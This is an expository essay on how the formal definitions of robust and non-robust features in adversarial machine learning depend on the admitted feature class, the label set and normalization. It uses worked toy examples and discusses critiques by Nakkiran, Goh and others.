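# How definitions of robust and non-robust features depend on the allowed functions, the labels and the normalization

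## The definitions in question

In machine learning, a non-robust feature is a pattern in the data that helps a program predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. A robust feature stays predictive under such changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the formal definitions of both in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and used them to explain why image-recognition programs fail on pictures that look ordinary to people. The definitions depend on which functions count as features, how many labels there are and how a feature is rescaled before it is measured. Critics have doubted whether, with the choices made in the paper, the definitions identify anything in the data.

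### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. The program receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Accuracy is the share of new pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

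*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a highly accurate network can misclassify a picture after a hardly perceptible change, found by searching for the change that most increases the network's error. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify the input, which is hard to explain if the weakness is a quirk of one network.

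Researchers define a "hardly perceptible" change by setting a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the Euclidean or L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a max-norm budget of 8/255 lets the adversary move every colour value in the picture by up to eight steps at once. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a Google network's classification of a picture with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

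They explain why so small a change is enough with a simple calculation. Suppose a program scores an input by a weighted sum of its n numbers, and the weights have average size m. An adversary who changes each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. This increase grows with n even when ε stays fixed, and even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.

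Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure: during training, one replaces or supplements the example pictures with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a costly form of it. Goodfellow and colleagues made it cheap with a one-step attack, and on adversarial pictures of handwritten digits the error rate of their network fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the method the form that most later work uses. With θ for the network's constants, L for the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and S for the set of allowed perturbations, one solves

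min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E[·] is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack on one picture x with label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked pictures.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered ("clean") pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. Their adversarially trained network got 87.3% of clean pictures right, and 45.8% under their 20-step attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Nine years later, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and, at the same budget, 75.28% robust accuracy, the share still correct after the worst perturbation. Such robust accuracy figures are upper limits, since a failed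 attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Across 186 robust models, the average loss in clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues looked to the data to explain why resistance to invisible changes costs accuracy on unchanged pictures. Training aims only at accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal that predicts the label, including signals that people cannot see and that a small perturbation overturns. Without those signals, the classifier is more robust but has less information to predict from. They supported this idea with experiments on relabelled pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists reliance on non-robust features among the possible explanations of adversarial examples, and *Useful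 nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical scans.

The formal framework starts with pairs (x, y) drawn from a data distribution D, where x is an input and the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is a function f from inputs to real numbers, and the set of all features is

F = { f : X → ℝ }

with X the space of possible inputs. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a function that measures how "furry" an image is, but F holds every other function too. "For convenience" they shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and unit variance on the data: E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1.

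A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, so the average measures how strongly the feature and the label are correlated. The feature's usefulness is the largest ρ that satisfies the inequality, and it cannot exceed 1 after the rescaling. If f reliably disagrees with the label, then −f is useful.

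A ρ-useful feature is robust, or more exactly γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the adversary may apply to x, such as all changes within a budget ε, and "inf" is the lowest value that the adversary can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The adversary sees each input and its label and picks the worst perturbation for that input. The robust usefulness is the average of the resulting values. It never exceeds the usefulness if the adversary may leave the input unchanged. It has no lower limit, because the rescaling fixes the feature's size only on clean inputs.

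The dispute arose over the term "useful, non-robust feature", which means a feature that is ρ-useful for some ρ "bounded away from zero" but not γ-robust for any γ ≥ 0. Its usefulness is positive but its robust usefulness is negative, so the adversary can, on average, make it point to the wrong label.

### Four pictures

An invented example with two cats (y = +1) and two dogs (y = −1) shows how the quantities behave. Two numbers describe each picture. The first, x₁, measures how clearly pointed ears show, and the second, x₂, measures a faint texture that no viewer would notice. The second cat's ears are hidden. Both numbers have mean zero, with standard deviations of 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the rescaled features are f₁(x) = x₁/3 and f₂(x) = 10·x₂. The adversary may change each number by at most ε = 0.2.

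| Picture | y | x₁ | x₂ | y·f₁, clean | y·f₁, worst case | y·f₂, clean | y·f₂, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | +1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1 | −1 |
| Cat B | +1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog C | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog D | −1 | −3 | −0.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1 | −1 |

For Cat A, the adversary lowers the texture from 0.1 to −0.1, and f₂ drops from 1 to −1. For the dogs, the adversary raises the texture by the same amount. The texture therefore has usefulness 1, the highest possible, but robust usefulness −1, which makes it a useful non-robust feature. The ears have usefulness 0.67 and robust usefulness 0.60, so they count as a robust feature. Because the definitions use averages over the data, a robust feature can still point the wrong way for a single input, as the ears do for Cat B even before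 any perturbation.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the adversary's budget ε. At ε = 0.05 the texture has robust usefulness 0.5, so it is a robust feature. At ε = 0.1 the adversary can bring x₂ exactly to zero in every picture, but no further, so the robust usefulness is 0. A robust feature must have robust usefulness of at least γ for some γ > 0, and a non-robust feature must fall short of every γ ≥ 0. The texture meets the threshold only for γ = 0, so it is neither.

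This takes an exact coincidence for f₂, but it is less rare among features that an adversary can switch off but not reverse. Let g equal +1 when x₂ is at least 0.1, −1 when x₂ is at most −0.1, and 0 in between. On the four pictures g has the same values as f₂, with mean zero and unit variance, yet its robust usefulness is exactly 0 for every budget above 0 and below 0.2. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, close the gap by calling every useful feature that is not robust non-robust. This convention is tidier, but it drops the idea that the adversary can flip the feature. Mouton and colleagues reopen the gap in their informal version, where a non-robust feature must become correlated with some other class after the perturbation.

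### From features to classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a vote among features:

C(x) = sgn( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

The sum runs over the features that the classifier uses, w_f is the weight of feature f, b is a constant offset and sgn returns the sign, +1 or −1. The simplest training loss that Ilyas and colleagues use is the average of −y times the expression in the brackets. For the four pictures, with weights w₁ on the ears and w₂ on the texture, that loss is −(0.67·w₁ + 1·w₂). A unit of weight on the texture lowers the loss more than a unit on the ears, and the texture's fragility does not affect the loss. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about standard training in general, where usefulness is the only property of a feature that counts.

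Under adversarial training with ε = 0.2 and positive weights, the loss becomes −(0.60·w₁ − 1·w₂), so any positive weight on the texture raises the loss. A negative weight raises it even more, because the adversary can then push the texture further in its original direction. The best weight on the texture is therefore zero. A classifier that weights both features equally gets all four clean pictures right but only Cat A right under attack. One that uses only the ears gets three of the four right with or without the attack.

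The definitions do not quite match the classifier, because robust usefulness is measured with a separate perturbation for each feature, whereas an attack on the whole classifier must use one perturbation against all the features. With positive weights, the classifier's average score under attack can therefore be better than the weighted sum of the robust usefulnesses, but not worse. The two are equal for the four pictures because a max-norm budget lets the adversary change ears and texture independently. Under an L2 budget, the adversary would have to divide the 0.2 between them.

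### Three assumptions

Ilyas and colleagues assumed two labels, rescaled features, and a feature class (the set of functions admitted as features) that contains every function. They treated two of these assumptions as conveniences. They say in a footnote to the two-label assumption that the framework "can be straightforwardly adapted" to the multi-class setting, but they don't give the adaptation. CIFAR-10, which they used in their experiments, has ten classes, so there is no single number y to multiply f(x) by.

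In an equally brief footnote on rescaling, Ilyas and colleagues write that the restriction can be removed "by simply shifting/scaling the definitions". The definitions do need some adjustment, because without rescaling the ears in the four pictures would have usefulness 2 and the texture 0.1, which reverses their order. Anyone could also raise either figure by multiplying the feature by a constant. Springer and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their version. Ilyas and colleagues dropped both footnotes from the NeurIPS version of their paper but kept the two-label set-up and the rescaling.

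Ilyas and colleagues comment on the framework as a whole, though they attach no such footnote to the admission of every function. In the longer version of the paper, they concede that the framework "does not necessarily capture" non-robust features exactly as one might intuitively think of them; the conference version omits "necessarily". Their example, which they credit to Gabriel Goh, is a feature that meets the definition only because it mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. They reply that classifiers relying on such mixtures would not have succeeded in their experiments. By their account, then, the experiments support a stronger and more fine-grained statement than the definitions can express, and they leave closing that gap to future work.

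## The objection that every function counts as a feature

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Ilyas and colleagues pointed out a clear advantage of allowing every function. Suppose that the inputs with one label lie on a small circle and those with the other label lie on a larger circle around the same centre. Neither coordinate is correlated with the label, but the distance from the centre determines it. A feature class that contained only the raw coordinates would exclude this pattern, while the class of all functions includes every pattern. The reviewer also remarked that p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, is a feature of maximal usefulness. This is correct up to the rescaling, and it means that a perfect classifier is the most useful feature when the input determines the label. F therefore contains complete classifiers as well as the properties, such as ears or texture,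 that a classifier might use to predict the label.

### A vulnerable classifier as its own non-robust feature

Counting a classifier's final answers as features leads to an awkward argument. Suppose two labels are equally common and a classifier C gives each answer equally often.

1. A feature is any function from inputs to real numbers.
2. C is such a function. Its values are +1 and −1.
3. Because C gives each answer half of the time, it has mean zero and unit variance, and the rescaling leaves it as it is.
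4. The product y · C(x) is +1 when C is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the clean accuracy is a, the usefulness of C is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.
5. Under attack, the worst value of y · C(x + δ) is +1 if C stays right for every allowed perturbation, and −1 otherwise. If the robust accuracy is r, the robust usefulness of C is 2r − 1.

Every such classifier with clean accuracy above 50% and robust accuracy below 50% is therefore a useful non-robust feature. When the labels are equally common, any classifier that beats guessing meets the first condition, and ordinary networks easily meet the second. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made a normally trained CIFAR-10 network predict a chosen wrong class in 99.6% of attempts, with perturbations of at most 8/255 in max norm. Splitting the ten classes into two groups of five turns this network into a two-group classifier,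 and each attack can target a class in the other group. If these attacks succeed as often, the classifier has a robust accuracy of at most 0.4%, and its output has a robust usefulness of at most −0.99.

Ilyas and colleagues claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features. Under the formal definition, this is true of every classifier C that meets the two conditions, whatever the data look like, because C is itself a feature that C relies on. In the voting model, C is a vote with a single feature, C itself, at weight 1. Even a network that became vulnerable by memorising wrongly labelled pictures, a case that Nakkiran constructs, relies on a useful non-robust feature in this sense. The claim was supposed to distinguish between vulnerability caused by the data and vulnerability caused by such accidents of training, but under this definition it is a tautology.

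In a 2019 Reddit discussion of the paper, a commenter made a short version of this argument to Andrew Ilyas (posting as andrew_ilyas). Ilyas agreed that trained classifiers are features and that robust and non-robust features are therefore guaranteed to exist, which he described as a sanity check. But he replied that the existence of a feature is different from a network using it. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that adversarial examples "correspond to features by definition", since the paper defines a feature as anything that helps generalisation. He cited the experiments on relabelled pictures as evidence that they do help.

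The distinction between existence and use is fair but hard to draw inside the formal framework. In that framework, a classifier is a set of features with weights, and many different sets give the same predictions on every input, always including the set that contains only C. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations that feed a network's final linear classifier as the features the network uses. That choice gives "use" a meaning and also replaces the class of all functions with a much smaller one.

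The argument has a gap. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, an adversary can change its prediction from right to wrong on 30% of inputs. Most people would call that classifier vulnerable, yet its output has a robust usefulness of 0.2 and so counts as a robust feature.

### Robust features and their twins

Nakkiran raised a broader objection in a footnote, calling the definition of non-robust features "vacuous". According to the footnote, every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, and every robust feature f has a non-robust twin f′, which equals f on the data with probability one but differs from it elsewhere. Nakkiran gives no proof, but there is a short one.

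Let the inputs be lists of n real numbers, and let the adversary make any change of size at most ε, for some ε > 0. Let U and V be two disjoint sets of inputs, each with probability zero. Each set is also countable, meaning its members can be listed one after another, and dense, meaning every ball around every input, however small, contains a member of the set.

Such sets exist for every distribution. Only countably many single inputs can have positive probability. Leave them out, pick a countable dense set U from the rest, and then pick V in the same way after leaving out U as well. Each member of U and V has probability zero, and countably many such points still have probability zero together. Now choose a number M > 0 and define

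f′(x) = −M if x is in U, +M if x is in V, and f(x) otherwise

On clean data, f′ equals f with probability one, so the two functions have the same usefulness, mean and variance. Normalization therefore rescales them in the same way.

Under attack the two functions come apart. Around any input x with label +1, the ball of radius ε contains a member of U. The adversary moves x there, and y · f′ becomes −M. If the label is −1, the adversary moves x to a member of V, where f′ is +M and y · f′ is again −M. The lowest value within reach is −M or below for every input, so the average is too:

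E[ inf over δ of y · f′(x + δ) ] ≤ −M

If f is useful, then f′ is exactly as useful, and its robust usefulness is as low as one cares to make it.

Let U contain the points (p + √2, q + √2) and V the points (p + √3, q + √3), where p and q are any fractions. None of the four pictures is in either set. Cat A lies at (5, 0.1), and the point (3.6 + √2, −1.3 + √2), roughly (5.014, 0.114), is in U and well within the budget of 0.2 of Cat A. With M = 10, the twin of the ears feature drops from 1.67 to −10 at that point. The twin's usefulness is still 0.67, but its robust usefulness is −10, compared with 0.60 for the ears feature.

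Nakkiran's claim about "every distribution" has one exception, which is when the input carries no information about the label and so no feature is useful. The proof works in all other cases, even if the size of a feature's values is capped. With M = 1, the twin of a classifier still has values +1 and −1, and its robust accuracy is zero. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use a variant of the definition that measures how often a feature's sign matches the label, with and without an attack, instead of correlation. The twin's robust accuracy is also zero by this measure.

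Twins also close the gap in the tautology argument. Let h be −1 on U, +1 on V and 0 everywhere else. For any classifier C,

C = ½ · (C + 2h) + ½ · (C − 2h)

and each bracket is a twin of C with a robust usefulness of −1 or lower. A classifier that no attack can fool is therefore an equal vote between two non-robust features, both as useful as the classifier itself. If all functions are admitted, relying on useful non-robust features does not distinguish fragile classifiers from robust ones.

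The proof uses a fact familiar from the theory of robust classification. Two classifiers that agree with probability one have the same error rate without an adversary, but their error rates can differ when there is one. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) notes this and uses a stricter notion of equivalence, under which two optimal robust classifiers are equivalent only if every classifier that lies between them is also optimal. For data on a line with a probability density, Frank proves that each optimal robust classifier is equivalent to one in which each label's region consists of intervals longer than 2ε. Scattered sets like U and V therefore offer no advantage in the search for the most robust classifier, and they are a problem only when one asks whether a non-robust function exists.

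The problem resembles Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t and blue after it, so every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the riddle with non-robust features to ask which of them are real properties and which are artefacts of the networks. The parallel with twins is even closer, but twins are harder to rule out in one respect. Examining emeralds after t would settle whether they are green or grue, whereas no amount of clean data, past or future, separates a feature from its twin. Goodman could not rule out "grue" by the form of its definition, because "green" can equally well be defined in terms of "grue". He concluded that only the established use of a word favours one over the other. The grounds for ruling out twins must likewise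 come from somewhere other than the clean data.

### Patterns in the data

The formal definition does not require features to be patterns in the data, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features in their abstract as "derived from patterns in the data distribution". Such a requirement might seem to exclude the twin, but it is hard to write one that does, because the twin's correlation with the label is as much a pattern in the data as the original feature's.

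*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) considers only "data features", defined as features that are statistically correlated with the data distribution. Every useful feature meets this definition, and so does its twin. In practice, the paper uses a different test. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measure how much the four networks' average output changes when the attacked picture replaces the clean one. They divide this change by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes involved. A result near 1 indicates that the attack altered a data feature, while a result near 0 indicates a blind spot specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

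This procedure rejects twins, because four independently trained networks would not share the same exceptional points. It also seems to track something stable. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. But the procedure sorts by how the networks respond and doesn't use the correlation with the data. Crawford and colleagues also expect it to fail for network designs and datasets where performance varies a lot between training runs.

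Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, change the definition more thoroughly. They object that the original definition tests a feature on the same task that produced it, so a meaningless shortcut can count as useful. They treat a feature as a filter that turns one picture into another, and train networks on the filtered pictures in four ways, only one of which is ordinary training with labels. A filter counts as useful only if all four lead to good classification. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on pictures reduced to their robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures give, with all four training methods. For non-robust features, the lowest figure was 31%.

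The proof from twins does not apply to this version. In Li and colleagues' formulas, the filter acts only on clean training pictures, and the adversary attacks the trained network afterwards. A filter and its twin produce the same training pictures with probability one, so they receive the same scores. However, these scores depend on the network and the training method as well as the data. Mouton and colleagues' notion of a useful feature "learned by" a model also depends on the network and its training, although the formal definitions they cite from the 2019 paper do not mention learning.

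### Continuity and slope

Suppose we allow only continuous functions, which include the usual networks. This rules out the construction with the dense sets U and V, but narrow spikes have the same effect. In the example with four pictures, we can give the ears feature a large value of the wrong sign at a point 0.1 away from each picture and have it return to normal within a radius of 0.05 of that point. The feature is still continuous and its values at the pictures don't change, but an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can reach every spike.

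If the data fill the space without gaps, one can place the spikes on a grid fine enough that every input has a spike of each sign within ε. The spikes then cover a small share q of the data. If f stays between −M and M, the usefulness changes by at most 2Mq. The mean and variance also change little, and q goes to zero as the spikes get thinner. The robust usefulness stays at −M however thin the spikes are. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a max-norm budget of 8/255, such a grid has 16^3,072 points for each sign. Nobody could build this function and no training procedure would find it, but the definition requires only that it exist. Requiring functions to be smooth doesn't solve the problem, because spikes can be smooth.

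What a spike cannot avoid is being steep. One might therefore limit how steep a feature may be, by requiring for some number L that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. A perturbation of size at most ε then changes the feature by at most L · ε, so y · f(x + δ) is never lower than y · f(x) − L · ε. Averaging over the data gives, for a feature of usefulness ρ,

robust usefulness ≥ ρ − L · ε

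If L is below ρ/ε, the right-hand side is positive, so the feature class contains no non-robust feature of usefulness ρ or more, whatever the data. For ρ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, any L below 15.9 is small enough.

The formula holds exactly for the features of the four pictures. It gives 0.67 − 0.2/3 = 0.60 for the ears, which have slope 1/3, and 1 − 10 · 0.2 = −1 for the texture, which has slope 10. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the inequality is always an equality for linear features.

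The answer can flip just as mechanically on the other side of the threshold. Imagine finitely many pictures with equally common labels, each more than 2ε away from every other. The most useful features equal the label y on every picture and have usefulness 1. If L is below 1/ε, every such feature is robust. If L is slightly above 1/ε, the class also contains a non-robust one, which equals y at each picture but changes to y · (1 − L · ε), a value of the wrong sign, at a point exactly ε away. This is true whatever the pictures show. The choice of L therefore determines whether there are non-robust features of usefulness 1, and the data give no basis for that choice.

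### Intrinsic definitions

The footnote on vacuity is part of Nakkiran's broader demand for an intrinsic definition of non-robust features, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the classifiers considered or the training sample drawn. This matters because Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the data. If a dataset has non-robust features under one choice of feature class but not under another, then finding them partly reflects that choice.

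No definition of robustness can depend only on the data, because someone has to specify the perturbations. Ilyas made this point in the Reddit thread, where he called the division into robust and non-robust features basically human-determined. Once the norm and the budget are fixed, a definition can still depend only on the data. The 2019 definition technically does, since it allows all functions and so favours no family of classifiers, but it gives the same answer for every distribution in which the input is informative. Bounding the functions' slope or allowing only trained networks makes the answer vary between datasets, but the answer then also depends on the restriction.

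Some researchers give up the demand. Springer and colleagues write that "a feature is a property of a classifier," and by a feature they mean one unit of a network's penultimate layer. In their published reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) discuss Nakkiran's experiments but not the footnote. They say that they never meant to blame the data alone. They write that data may admit useful non-robust functions that a given model never learns, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples. This position is sensible, and it makes the existence of such functions matter much less than the 2019 definition suggests.

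One way to keep the demand is to judge each feature by its most robust twin, so that exceptional points off the data no longer count against it. This is informative only if some pictures lie close together. Among the four pictures, Cat B and Dog C differ only by 0.2 in texture, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can turn either into the other. Because of the pictures themselves, then, no twin of the texture can have a robust usefulness above 0. But when every two pictures lie more than 2ε apart, each feature has a twin that stays constant within ε of each picture and loses nothing under attack. No useful feature is then non-robust, which is as uninformative as the original verdict that every useful feature has a non-robust twin.

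This idea also doesn't deal with features that mix a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, a construction that Ilyas and colleagues credit to Goh. Nakkiran describes a distribution of pictures that are entirely white or entirely black, apart from slight noise in each pixel and a wrong label on one picture in ten. Nakkiran argues that it has no non-robust features under any reasonable intrinsic definition. But such a mixture can be built here from two functions, s and g. The function s is +1 for white pictures and −1 for black ones. The function g alternates between +1 and −1 as the value of the first pixel passes through stripes 0.005 wide, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The noise spreads that pixel evenly over the stripes, so g is unrelated to the label. The feature 0.6 · s + 0.8 · g has unit variance and a usefulness of 0.48. An adversary with a budget of 0.01 can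 always set g to the wrong sign, so the robust usefulness is −0.32. The stripes lie where the data are, so every twin has the same weakness.

An intrinsic definition would therefore have to exclude both twins and such mixtures. Nakkiran knew of no satisfactory definition, and Goh called it an open problem to find a definition that separates mixtures from features whose usefulness is itself fragile.

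## What centring and scaling change

Ilyas and colleagues admit only features with mean zero and unit variance. This excludes hardly anything, because one can give almost any function f these properties by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

f̂(x) = (f(x) − μ) / σ

The exceptions are functions without a finite variance and functions that are constant on the data, whose σ is zero. A function that ignores the picture is constant in this sense, and so is the function h from the previous section, which is nonzero only at exceptional points of probability zero. The function h has no normalized version, although an adversary can move it to −1 or +1 from any picture.

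Both μ and σ are computed on clean pictures, so unit variance limits the feature's values on those pictures. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of them can give the feature an absolute value of 10 or more. Unit variance doesn't limit the values on perturbed pictures, so an adversary may be able to push the feature to 10, or far higher, from every picture in the data.

### Usefulness as a covariance

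Let m be the average label, E[y]. If the label +1 has base rate p, then m = 2p − 1, which is zero when the two labels are equally common. Putting f̂ into the definition of usefulness gives

usefulness = (E[y · f(x)] − μ · m) / σ = Cov(y, f) / σ

where Cov, the covariance, is the average of a product minus the product of the two averages. If we also divided by the label's standard deviation, √(1 − m²), we would get the ordinary correlation coefficient, which never exceeds 1. The usefulness of a normalized feature therefore cannot exceed √(1 − m²).

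This ceiling on usefulness is 1 for equally common labels, 0.6 when 90% of the data carry one label, and about 0.2 when 99% do. With a fixed threshold of ρ = 0.25, even a perfect test for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred would not count as useful. The ceiling is lower if the input does not fully determine the label. In that case the most useful feature is p(y|x), as the NeurIPS reviewer of Ilyas and colleagues remarked. After centring and scaling, its usefulness is the standard deviation of E[y|x], the average label given the input.

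Normalization does not affect which perturbation the adversary picks. The term y · μ/σ is the same for every perturbation, so whatever minimises y · f̂ also minimises y · f. If R is the robust usefulness of f before centring and scaling, then

robust usefulness = (R − μ · m) / σ

Centring subtracts the same amount, μ · m, from the clean figure and the attacked figure, so it doesn't change how much a feature loses under attack. It only shifts both figures relative to zero. When the labels are equally common, m is zero and centring changes neither figure.

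### Scale

Dividing a feature by its standard deviation σ doesn't change the sign of its usefulness or robust usefulness, so a useful non-robust feature is still one if we multiply it by 1,000. Scale matters only when we compare these values with a nonzero threshold or across features.

Such comparisons are central to the account of training, however. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues use can fall for ever unless the weights are limited. If the sum of the squared weights is fixed, the best weights are proportional to the usefulness of each feature. For the four pictures, that means 0.67 for the rescaled ears and 1 for the rescaled texture. As with equal weights, the classifier then gets all four clean pictures right, but only Cat A right under attack.

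A classifier trained on the raw numbers x₁ and x₂, which have usefulness 2 and 0.1, weights the ears twenty times as heavily as the texture. It does as well as one that uses only the ears, with or without the attack. With the same data and loss, the scale of the features determines whether training produces a fragile or a robust classifier. The claim that standard training prefers the more useful feature therefore depends on the features having unit variance during training.

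Statisticians know this effect from regression with a penalty on large weights. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) examines input columns that contain only zeros and ones. If a share q of the entries are ones, the column's variance is q − q², which is 0.25 for q = 0.5 and about 0.01 for q = 0.01. The fitted weight depends on this variance, so the choice of scaling affects how strongly the penalty shrinks the weights of columns with few ones. For the elastic net, which penalises both the absolute and the squared weights, no scaling in the family the paper considers removes the dependence on q.

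Neural networks often rescale their own activations. Batch normalization, for example, centres and scales them using the mean and variance of each small batch of training pictures. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compares networks of the same design trained with and without it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) without batch normalization had 92.15% clean accuracy and 29.24% accuracy under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. With it, clean accuracy rose to 95.6% and robust accuracy fell to 9.15%. Benz and colleagues conjecture that batch normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features, but it also affects training in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Batch normalization changes the network itself, unlike normalization in the definitions of robust and non-robust features,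 which changes only how we describe a given network.

### Unequal base rates

Suppose that 90% of the pictures have the label +1, so m = 0.8, and that a classifier C gives the correct label, +1 or −1, for every clean picture. The mean of C is 0.8 and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. Its usefulness is 0.6, the highest possible at this base rate. An attacker can flip C on 25% of the positive pictures, which make up 22.5% of the data, but on none of the negative ones. Then

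R = 0.775 − 0.225 = 0.55

robust usefulness = (0.55 − 0.8 · 0.8) / 0.6 = −0.15

Without centring C is a robust feature, and with centring it is a useful non-robust feature.

Without centring, a function that equals +1 for every picture would rank as an excellent robust feature even though it ignores the picture. Its uncentred usefulness is 0.8, and its robust usefulness is the same because no attack can change it. Normalization excludes this function, and nothing is lost because the voting model already has a constant offset b that can account for the base rate. The constant function is also a natural baseline for C. Always answering +1 is right for 90% of the pictures, attacked or not, whereas C is right for only 77.5% of them under attack, so a negative figure for C seems fair.

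For a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, the formula gives a positive robust usefulness exactly when the robust accuracy exceeds (1 + μ · m)/2, which is 82% here, not 90%. Random guessing that matches how often C gives each output on clean pictures, with +1 for 90% of pictures and −1 for the rest, has the same accuracy, since 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

| Positive pictures that the attacker can flip | Robust accuracy of C | Robust usefulness, uncentred | Robust usefulness, centred |
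|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 15% | 86.5% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 77.5% | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| 60% | 46% | −0.08 | −1.20 |

When the attacker can flip 15% of the positive pictures, C still counts as a robust feature, although always answering +1 would be more accurate under attack.

This happens in ordinary data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds around opposite points. In one example, 20% of the data are positive, each cloud's centre lies one standard deviation from the midpoint, and the adversary can move each input by up to half a standard deviation in L2 distance. The classifier with the best clean accuracy is right on 88.8% of clean inputs and 79.2% under attack, slightly below the 80% achieved by always answering −1. Its output still has a centred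 robust usefulness of 0.24. The most robust classifier sets the threshold for answering +1 twice as high and reaches 81.4% under attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove that an attack acts like an increase in the imbalance between the classes. When the classes are equally common, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is also the most robust.

A worse problem appears when the attacker targets the rare label. Suppose that −1 marks a disease in the 90% example, and that the attacker can hide every case but cannot change C's answer for any healthy patient. Under attack, C answers +1 for everyone, so its output carries no information about the label. Yet R = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the centred robust usefulness is (0.8 − 0.64)/0.6 = 0.27, so C counts as a robust feature.

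The cause is that μ comes from clean data, so a centred feature need not have mean zero once the adversary has acted. If x′ is the picture after the worst perturbation, then

robust usefulness = Cov(y, f̂(x′)) + m · E[f̂(x′)]

For the hidden disease, the covariance is 0 and the second term is 0.27. The second term is positive because the attack raises C's average output from 0.8 to 1 and most labels are positive. When the attacker can flip 25% of the positive pictures, the covariance is 0.45 and the second term is −0.60. C's robust usefulness is then negative, although its attacked output is still positively correlated with the label. An adversary can therefore flip a non-robust feature's correlation with the label when the labels are equally common, but not in general.

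One could instead give both labels equal weight by averaging y · f separately over the positive and negative pictures, then taking the mean of the two averages. The shift then cancels out. C has a robust usefulness of 0.75 when the attacker can flip a quarter of the positive pictures, and 0 when the attacker can hide every case of the disease. Both figures seem sensible, but equal weighting measures usefulness in an imagined population where half of the patients are ill.

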